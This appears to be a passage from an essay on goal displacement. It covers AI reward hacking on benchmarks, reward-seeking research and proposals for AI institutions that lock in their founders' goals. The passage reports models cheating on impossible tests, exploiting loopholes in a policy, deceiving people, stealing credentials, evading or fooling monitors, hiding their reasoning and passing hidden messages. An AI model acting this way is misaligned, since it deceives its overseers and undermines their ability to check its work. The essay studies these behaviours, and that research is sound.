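It can be hard to decide whether a shortcut is cheating. dave.engineer's *Surprises hidden in the Claude Opus 4.5 System Card* (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of a test in which a customer wanted to change a basic economy flight. The airline did not allow changes to such tickets, so the benchmark expected a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 instead upgraded the cabin and then changed the flight. Anthropic called this solution insightful and legitimate in its announcement, but an airline that wanted to discourage changes might disagree.

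In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's finding that the behavior stopped when the policy stated that it was meant to prevent any path to a change. This fits the dog stories, where models used a purpose that someone had given them. It also suggests that without a stated purpose, a model working for a customer may exploit loopholes in a rule's wording.

### What reduced the cheating

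Instructions reduced cheating much more in ImpossibleBench than in METR's test, probably because the strictest ones told the model what to do instead of cheating. If a test contradicted the description, the model was to stop and explain the problem. Zhong and colleagues also tried letting models end a task by requesting human help.

| Change | Model | Cheating rate before | Cheating rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
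| Strictest instructions, simpler tasks | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strictest instructions, simpler tasks | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Option to request help, realistic tasks | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to request help, realistic tasks | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions told models to follow the description and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so the contradiction may explain some of the cheating. On the realistic tasks, stricter instructions alone lowered GPT-5's cheating rate only from 66 to 54 percent, and the option to request help had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Still, giving a model a way to report failure should make it less likely to fake success.

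Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also made models worse at tasks they could do honestly. Letting models read the tests but not edit them preserved honest performance and prevented one kind of cheating. Other models, used as monitors, caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on simpler tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on realistic ones.

Changes to training may matter more, because a model's learning to cheat can lead it to misbehave in other ways. In a 2025 study by Anthropic, as Rogero summarizes it, models that learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human preferences removed this behavior from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. Bevan and Hood had a similar fear about hospitals, that honest managers might learn that gaming was rewarded.

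Anthropic had more success with "inoculation prompting", which tells the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model may still exploit the grader, but doing so no longer teaches it to disobey. Researchers do not fully understand why this works, and later work has found gaps. Penalizing a model for writing about cheating in its chain of thought is riskier, because the model can learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating.

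OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, describes a test with difficult or impossible tasks. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorized target 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. Even within one setting, a model that fails 3 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of completing 100 attempts without a failure. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions whether OpenAI could have fixed the problem so quickly, since the two models came out less than two months apart and may have had similar training. That argument relies on guesses about their training.

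Anthropic, assessing its own models' attacks on outside systems, likewise suggested that new training environments had improved later models. It also admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed the risk of such severe misbehavior, and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

### What takes the place of a career

Blau's interviewers hid job openings because their records affected their ratings. A model has no salary or pension, but training has changed it in response to its scores. This could produce a habit, similar to Merton's trained incapacity, that the model repeats regardless of who grades it, such as adding a command that skips difficult tests. It could also produce reward-seeking, in which the model acts on its prediction of what the grader rewards, which is closer to what the interviewers did.

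*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives a simple example of reward-seeking. When a user asked for a random odd number but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, a model answered 4.

To measure this tendency, the researchers trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders preferred one style of code while users, or OpenAI's leaders, preferred another. The other set reversed the preferences. If both copies wrote what their graders supposedly preferred, the model was following the grader. The researchers applied this test to versions of o3 saved at several points in its training, before any safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often but responded to other authorities about as much as before. Whether the late version kept a promise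 to a supervisor also depended much more on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

Training can therefore give a machine something like the motive that automation seemed likely to remove. The remedy depends on whether the agent is acting out of habit or seeking reward, because blocking one trick may end a habit but leave a reward-seeking agent looking for another. When Qwen's developers blocked certain commands that agents had used to find answers, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

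In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a Claude model on 80 environments they knew to be hackable. In simulations, it stole passwords and other credentials, attacked outside companies to obtain an answer key and tried to evade safety monitoring. Before this training, the model never made such attacks. Yet the trained model appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader or when misbehavior would not earn a high reward. The researchers found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sought rewards beyond the current task, much like an official who will do anything to meet this month's quota but does not care about promotion.

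This model came from an experiment designed to produce reward hacking, so ordinary models may be much less extreme. But it behaved well when there was no grader, so such a model is hard to detect with tests that give it nothing to gain.

### Whether a finished model still optimizes

A city could still face these problems with an enforcer that had finished training and no longer learned from its scores. The models in METR's tests and ImpossibleBench had also finished training, and nothing they did there changed their parameters, but they tried one approach after another within a task. Allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised their average cheating rate on one set of tasks from 33 to 38 percent.

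Unlike the Chilean fish vendors, who carried tricks from one inspection to the next, a model with fixed weights does not automatically carry a trick from one case to another, but it can if it has a memory or can leave notes for other agents. During training, OpenAI's models passed messages through an internal software system for over two months, and the company did not notice until the system crashed.

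The people who run a model can also optimize its behavior without changing the model. In the 2022 experiments, best-of-*n* left the language model unchanged, but the gold score still fell when the researchers selected too hard on the proxy. A city does the same thing if it tries 50 versions of its enforcer's instructions and keeps the one with the most violations marked as corrected. That version may get the most buildings repaired, or it may make the agent quickest to mark a violation as corrected. The city cannot tell which without sending someone to look at the buildings.

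## Proposals for AI institutions that preserve founding goals

The founders of a regime cannot check whether it still pursues their aims after they die, but some researchers think advanced AI could do this for them. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that institutions run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) could faithfully pursue a wide variety of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They do not argue that anyone will build such institutions. If they are right, automation could prevent goal displacement instead of making it worse.

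### What the argument needs

Founders must record their goals in detail and keep the record intact. Writing does this poorly, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. Founders with AGI could instead store a mind, which might be a digital copy of a human brain, if that becomes possible, or an AI that had questioned them at length about difficult cases. Copying errors would be a small obstacle. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a 1 percent chance of going wrong before the next check. With three independent copies and a majority vote, the chance of keeping a wrong digit is 0.03 percent, and with five it is about 0.001 percent. If the copies were kept on several continents, the record would survive any local fire or earthquake.

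Someone must also build AI that really pursues the stored goals. Finnveden and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, but they think founders would have an easier task than AI companies do. Human-level AI would be enough, and a dominant institution could ban rival systems, which would allow its own AI to be slow and very expensive to check. Small differences between the AI's values and the founders' might not matter. For example, an AI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction could judge some borderline cases differently from its makers, provided it stops the flagrant violations.

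The AI's goals must stay the same while it learns. An enforcer has to keep learning to be useful, but new facts could change its goals, as they sometimes change people's values. To guard against this, the institution could often reset its AI to an earlier, tested version. It could also have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put important decisions to many copies with different backgrounds.

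Finally, the institution must be able to withstand attempts to overthrow it. The argument assumes it already dominates the world militarily and economically. Past regimes fell to invaders, to successors with other ideas or to their own soldiers. AI soldiers would not grow old, and if their goals were stable they would not change sides. The institution could also assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues cite a price of about $10 an hour for computing power comparable to a human brain. At that price, the surveillance would cost $87,600 per person per year, more than almost any country produces per person. They expect the price to fall steeply, and a hundredfold fall would reduce the yearly cost to $876 per person. They also think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

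They are most confident that the goals could be stored and the institution defended. They are less sure that the AI would adopt the right goals and keep them, the two steps where goal displacement would occur.

### Cases the founders did not foresee

When a new kind of case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, explain the case and ask for a decision. The copy might have to learn a great deal about a changed world first. Finnveden and colleagues admit that it is then hard to tell a change of values from a sensible response to new facts. They suggest three warning signs:

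- The better-informed copy wants something that plainly contradicts values the original stated clearly.
- A less-informed copy, given a short and accurate account of what the better-informed one wants, is confident that this breaks a rule it never wanted broken.
- The decision depends on something irrelevant, such as the order in which the copy heard the arguments.

If the copies still could not agree, the institution could choose a safe but not ideal option, then keep its AI away from the argument that had caused the disagreement. At the extreme, it could halt philosophical inquiry, technological progress and social change in general to prevent cases that the original values did not cover.

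Merton described officials who coped badly with cases their rules did not fit. This institution would instead prevent such cases from arising, which Finnveden and colleagues present as an extreme possibility, not a recommendation. Their argument is about whether an institution can keep its goals stable, not whether it would achieve them. A regime founded to make people prosperous would serve that goal very badly if it banned new technology, even if every AI in it remained loyal.

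### Later versions and critics

The philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), using the example of a constitution that AGI enforces. He compares reloading the original AGI to check on its successors to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. He also stresses that rulers would not need all the technology at once. A government that could secure its power for 10 years might use that time to secure it for the next 20, and then use those 20 years to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

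*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which MacAskill wrote with Fin Moorhouse, adds that AI could let countries make irrevocable commitments. A country might commit itself to retaliate against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliating would hurt it too. The threat is meant to prevent the attack, but if the attack came anyway, the AI would still retaliate. The founders would want this form of means-ends inversion, because the threat deters enemies only if they expect the AI to carry it out even after deterrence has failed.

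The economist Robin Hanson objected in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022) that even a power that dominated Earth would have to compete with alien civilizations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues accept that exception, but it hardly matters to founders who would be content to have their goals preserved for 300 years.

A more serious objection is that AI will not keep values that people force on it. *Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that advanced systems will pretend to hold the values in their constitutions while looking for ways to delete or bypass them. It argues that those values will last only if AI shares them, including respect for autonomy, and people respect the AI's autonomy in return. The evidence does not justify such a confident prediction. The reward-seeking Claude model tried to evade monitoring, but apparently only to raise its score.

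### Thirty years under a fixed text

Even if the argument succeeds completely, the institution would be preserving a specification, such as a text, a formula or a stored mind, that the founders made to serve some purpose. Error correction can keep every digit of the specification unchanged without ensuring that it still suits the world. If it does not, the institution will have failed to preserve the founders' purpose even though it preserved the specification exactly.

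The strength of this objection depends on what the founders store. Imagine a country of 10 million citizens, 800,000 of whom cannot afford enough to eat. A year's food for one person costs $1,000. The founders, who have lived through a famine, declare that no citizen will go hungry and leave an incorruptible AI to enforce this. Over the next thirty years, prices and incomes rise by 3 percent a year, a company invents a cheap drug that removes the feeling of hunger, and a million foreign workers settle in the country.

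In one version, the founders bind the AI to a text that requires it to pay $1,000 a year to every citizen whose income is below $5,000. At first, this covers exactly the 800,000 people who need help. By year thirty, a year's food costs $2,427, so the payment buys only 41 percent of it. The income limit has lost value too. If the poor citizens' incomes were spread evenly between zero and $5,000 at the start, only about 330,000 of them still qualify. The other 470,000 earn more dollars than before but can buy no more. Although the AI has always applied the text correctly, it now provides only 17 percent of the original help, because it covers 41 percent of the food for 41 percent of the poor.

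The founders could have prevented this by linking the amounts to prices, as many governments do. But they could provide only for changes they foresaw. When they wrote "citizen", everyone in the country was one, so the word excluded nobody. By year thirty it excludes a million residents, 100,000 of whom cannot afford enough food. A vaguer text, such as "no citizen goes hungry", would hold up better in some ways, but the AI would have to decide what counts as hunger, and somebody would have to tell it how.

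### Thirty years under a measure

Now suppose the founders give the AI a measure instead. Every year it asks citizens whether they went hungry in the past month, and its task is to make the share who answer yes as small as possible, at the lowest cost. The drug comes on sale after year ten at $100 a year per person, and supplies are limited at first. (Costs are in founding-year dollars.)

| Year | Citizens the AI feeds | Citizens it gives only the drug | Report hunger | Lack enough food | Annual cost |
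|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the founding | 0 | 0 | 8% | 8% | $0 |
| 10 | 800,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% | $800 million |
| 20 | 500,000 | 300,000 | 0% | 3% | $530 million |
| 30 | 0 | 800,000 | 0% | 8% | $80 million |

For ten years the measure works perfectly. By year thirty, as many citizens lack food as before the founding, but the score is still perfect and the program costs a tenth of what it did. Reports of hunger tracked lack of food only while the program reduced those reports by providing food. The perfect score also makes the problem harder to fix, because nobody is likely to ask for more money to end hunger when official hunger is zero.

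This is reward hacking, a risk that *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also associates with strong pressure to maximize a single value. The AI in the example needs no hostile motive. It follows the founders' instructions, and the wording of their survey question has not changed in thirty years.

### Thirty years with the founders on call

In the last version, the AI consults a stored model of the founders' judgment. The model includes information about the famine and why the founders cared about hunger, so the AI would presumably raise the payments as prices rose and reject the drug at once. The objection is weaker here, because a specification can include the ability to apply a purpose to new cases.

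Some evidence that AI can do this comes from contracts. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts, hid a clause, described a dispute that the clause would settle, and asked people and AI models to choose the right outcome from four options. Across three such disputes, members of the public were right 55 percent of the time, lawyers 59 percent and AI models 88 percent. The models did about as well on 119 other contracts, most of which were too recent to be in the training data of the two models with public cutoff dates.

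The models were right 93.6 percent of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual legal or commercial practice, but only 59.8 percent of the time when it didn't. Another model sorted the clauses into these groups, so the exact figures are only suggestive. Even 59.8 percent is far better than guessing, so the models must have used information from the rest of the contract. But founders of new regimes often care most about the points where they break with custom, and a stored model might be least reliable there.

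Voting among copies of an AI, as Finnveden and colleagues propose, would not catch errors that every copy shares. Using one AI judge for every case has the same weakness. Different models can also share errors. The six that Arbel and Hoffman tested all got the same five contracts wrong, and they all chose the same wrong answer on two of them.

The foreign workers pose a different problem. Every hidden clause had a correct answer because the parties had agreed on it, and Arbel and Hoffman say that their test reveals little about matters on which the parties would have disagreed. The founders may never have thought about foreigners. If half of them would have fed the newcomers and half would not, there is no common purpose for the model to recover. Madison and Hamilton defended the Constitution together in 1787 and 1788, yet in 1791 they disagreed over whether it allowed Congress to create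 a national bank. Anyone who consulted models of both men would still have had to choose between them. A living founder might also have changed her mind after twenty years with foreign neighbors, but resetting the stored model prevents it from learning from such experience.

The model starts with no knowledge of the past thirty years, so someone also has to brief it. It may approve the drug if the briefing reports that hunger has fallen to zero, but it will not if the briefing reports that 800,000 citizens are underfed. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues from Chinese history that power tends to move to whoever controls the information that reaches the ruler. Under the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who began as messengers gained the authority to put some reports before the emperor and delay others. According to a history that Niu quotes, their power eventually exceeded the chancellor's.

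Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies of an AI in different ways and letting some of them advise on how to brief the rest. This would help if one summary were slanted, but not if every summary relied on the same survey. Someone would then have to check the survey against direct measurements, such as people's weight or blood tests.

### Ways to protect the purpose

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, examines how people fill gaps in contracts. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday does not mention hurricanes or rotten peas, but law and custom supply the missing terms. A worker paid only to move boxes will still walk around a vase in her path because she knows that people would blame her for breaking it, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore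 want AI to learn to predict what a community would condemn rather than follow a fixed list of norms. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the comparison with contracts to language models.

An AI with this ability would probably see that people condemn giving the underfed a drug in place of food. But it would need to know which people to consult. After ten years of the drug, the citizens might see nothing wrong with it. They might also have come to think it shameful to leave foreign workers hungry. If the AI follows current opinion, the founding goal will change as opinion does. To follow opinion at the time of the founding instead, it would need a stored model of a whole community, which would be even harder to build than a model of the founders.

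Another approach is to leave the AI uncertain about its objective, which gives it a reason to ask. Suppose it is 90 percent sure that the founders only wanted to end the feeling of hunger. It values the plan to suppress hunger with drugs at 10 if that is right and at −40 if it is wrong, and asking someone first subtracts 1. If the answer is no, it drops the plan, for a value of 0 before that subtraction. Acting without asking therefore has an expected value of 5, and asking first has an expected value of 8.

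- Going ahead without asking: 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5
- Asking first: 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

The AI therefore asks, but with these values it would stop asking once it was more than 97.5 percent sure, even if that confidence was unjustified. Once the founders are dead, it must ask living people, who pay for the food and may prefer the cheaper answer.

Founders could also limit how hard the AI optimizes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw this lesson from Holmström and Milgrom's multitask model. A self-driving car, for instance, might need weaker rewards for speed so that it stays courteous to other drivers. In the hungry country, however, an easier target would not help. If the AI had to bring reported hunger down only to 1 percent, it would still use the drug, because that would still be the cheapest method. It would give the drug to 700,000 people instead of 800,000 and feed none of them. The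 founders could restrict the AI to methods they had tried themselves, but that would exclude better crops and cheaper ways of delivering food as well as the drug.

The remaining remedy is to give the AI reasons along with its rules. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Anthropic had stopped training its Claude models to follow a simple list of principles and would instead teach them why they should act in certain ways. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) compares this to trusting experienced professionals to use their judgment instead of making them follow rigid checklists. It keeps some absolute prohibitions but tries to explain the reasoning, because the company wants Claude to "understand and ideally agree".

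The hungry country's founders could similarly write that they had watched children starve and wanted people to have enough food to stay healthy. This would rule out the drug without mentioning it, much as a stated purpose stopped Claude from exploiting the gap in the airline's ticket policy. It would not settle whether "people" included foreigners, because explanations have gaps too, or what should happen if the AI understood the reasons and disagreed. Anthropic can rewrite its explanation or retrain the model, but the founders could not do this after they died.

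### The power to revise

Most of these remedies work better if living people can correct the AI. In year twenty, a legislature could replace the hunger survey with blood tests, and the AI would have to start feeding people again. But a legislature with that power might also change the goal to "no loyal citizen goes hungry".

The founders can make revision harder, but that affects repairs as well as betrayals. Some invented figures show the trade-off:

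| | Easy revision | Hard revision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance per decade that a needed repair passes | 60% | 10% |
| Average wait for the repair | 17 years | 100 years |
| Chance per decade that a majority abandons the goal | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that the goal survives 300 years | 4% | 74% |

If revision is easy, the country soon fixes its survey but will almost certainly abandon the goal within 300 years. Making revision hard will probably preserve the goal, but the AI may then give people the drug for a century before anyone can stop it.

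*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) finds the same difficulty in a proposal for the United States to guarantee that its AI will not help it trample on other countries. For the guarantee to last, each AI system would have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked it. Developers would have to suppress their ability to modify the AI's goals, an ability many researchers consider necessary for preventing accidents. The same technique could preserve malicious principles.

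A compromise would let people revise the measures but not the goals. Finnveden and colleagues favor a similar approach, suggesting that an institution might resist every change except those from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Replacing the survey with blood tests is clearly a repair. Feeding the foreign workers is harder to classify. If the founders meant "everyone who lives here", it corrects an outdated word, but if they meant "our own people", it changes the goal. Whoever decides which changes count as repairs therefore has some power over the goal.

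Founders may also want the wrong thing. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that values built into systems of government can persist after moral understanding has moved beyond them. MacAskill suggests that the American founders' liberal values may last extremely long, having already survived in "modified but recognisable form" for over 250 years. The modifications matter because the original Constitution protected slavery, and an AI that faithfully enforced the founders' compromise would have blocked the amendment abolishing slavery.

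### When the founding goal is oppressive

Suppose a dictator forbids meetings of more than ten people to prevent organized opposition, and dissidents respond by meeting in groups of nine. An AI that follows the rule's text leaves them alone but breaks up a funeral with twelve mourners. An AI that follows the rule's purpose allows the funeral and arrests the dissidents. The dictator's opponents therefore benefit when enforcement ignores the rule's purpose, and an enforcer with better judgment is more dangerous to them.

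In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) don't oppose using AI in government, but they want human officials to remain accountable, and to be varied and numerous enough to cope with a crisis. They draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that officials with different moral outlooks correct and complement one another. Some question their instructions or blow the whistle. Schmitz and Bryson fear that AI could reduce this variety and leave bureaucracies less able to resist extreme policies, even ones adopted lawfully.

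MacAskill imagines a Soviet Union in which every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was a copy of Stalin. Nobody in that state would warn dissidents or deliberately lose their files. Yet officials who can refuse to serve a dictator can also refuse to serve a decent government. In a country short of food, for example, one official might secretly feed foreign workers, and another might turn away citizens she considered lazy.

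Loopholes are also uncertain protection while the dictator is alive, because he can lower the limit from ten people to three as soon as he hears about the groups of nine. If he dies and leaves a text that nobody can revise, his opponents can keep finding loopholes in it for generations. A stored model of his judgment would keep closing those loopholes after his death.
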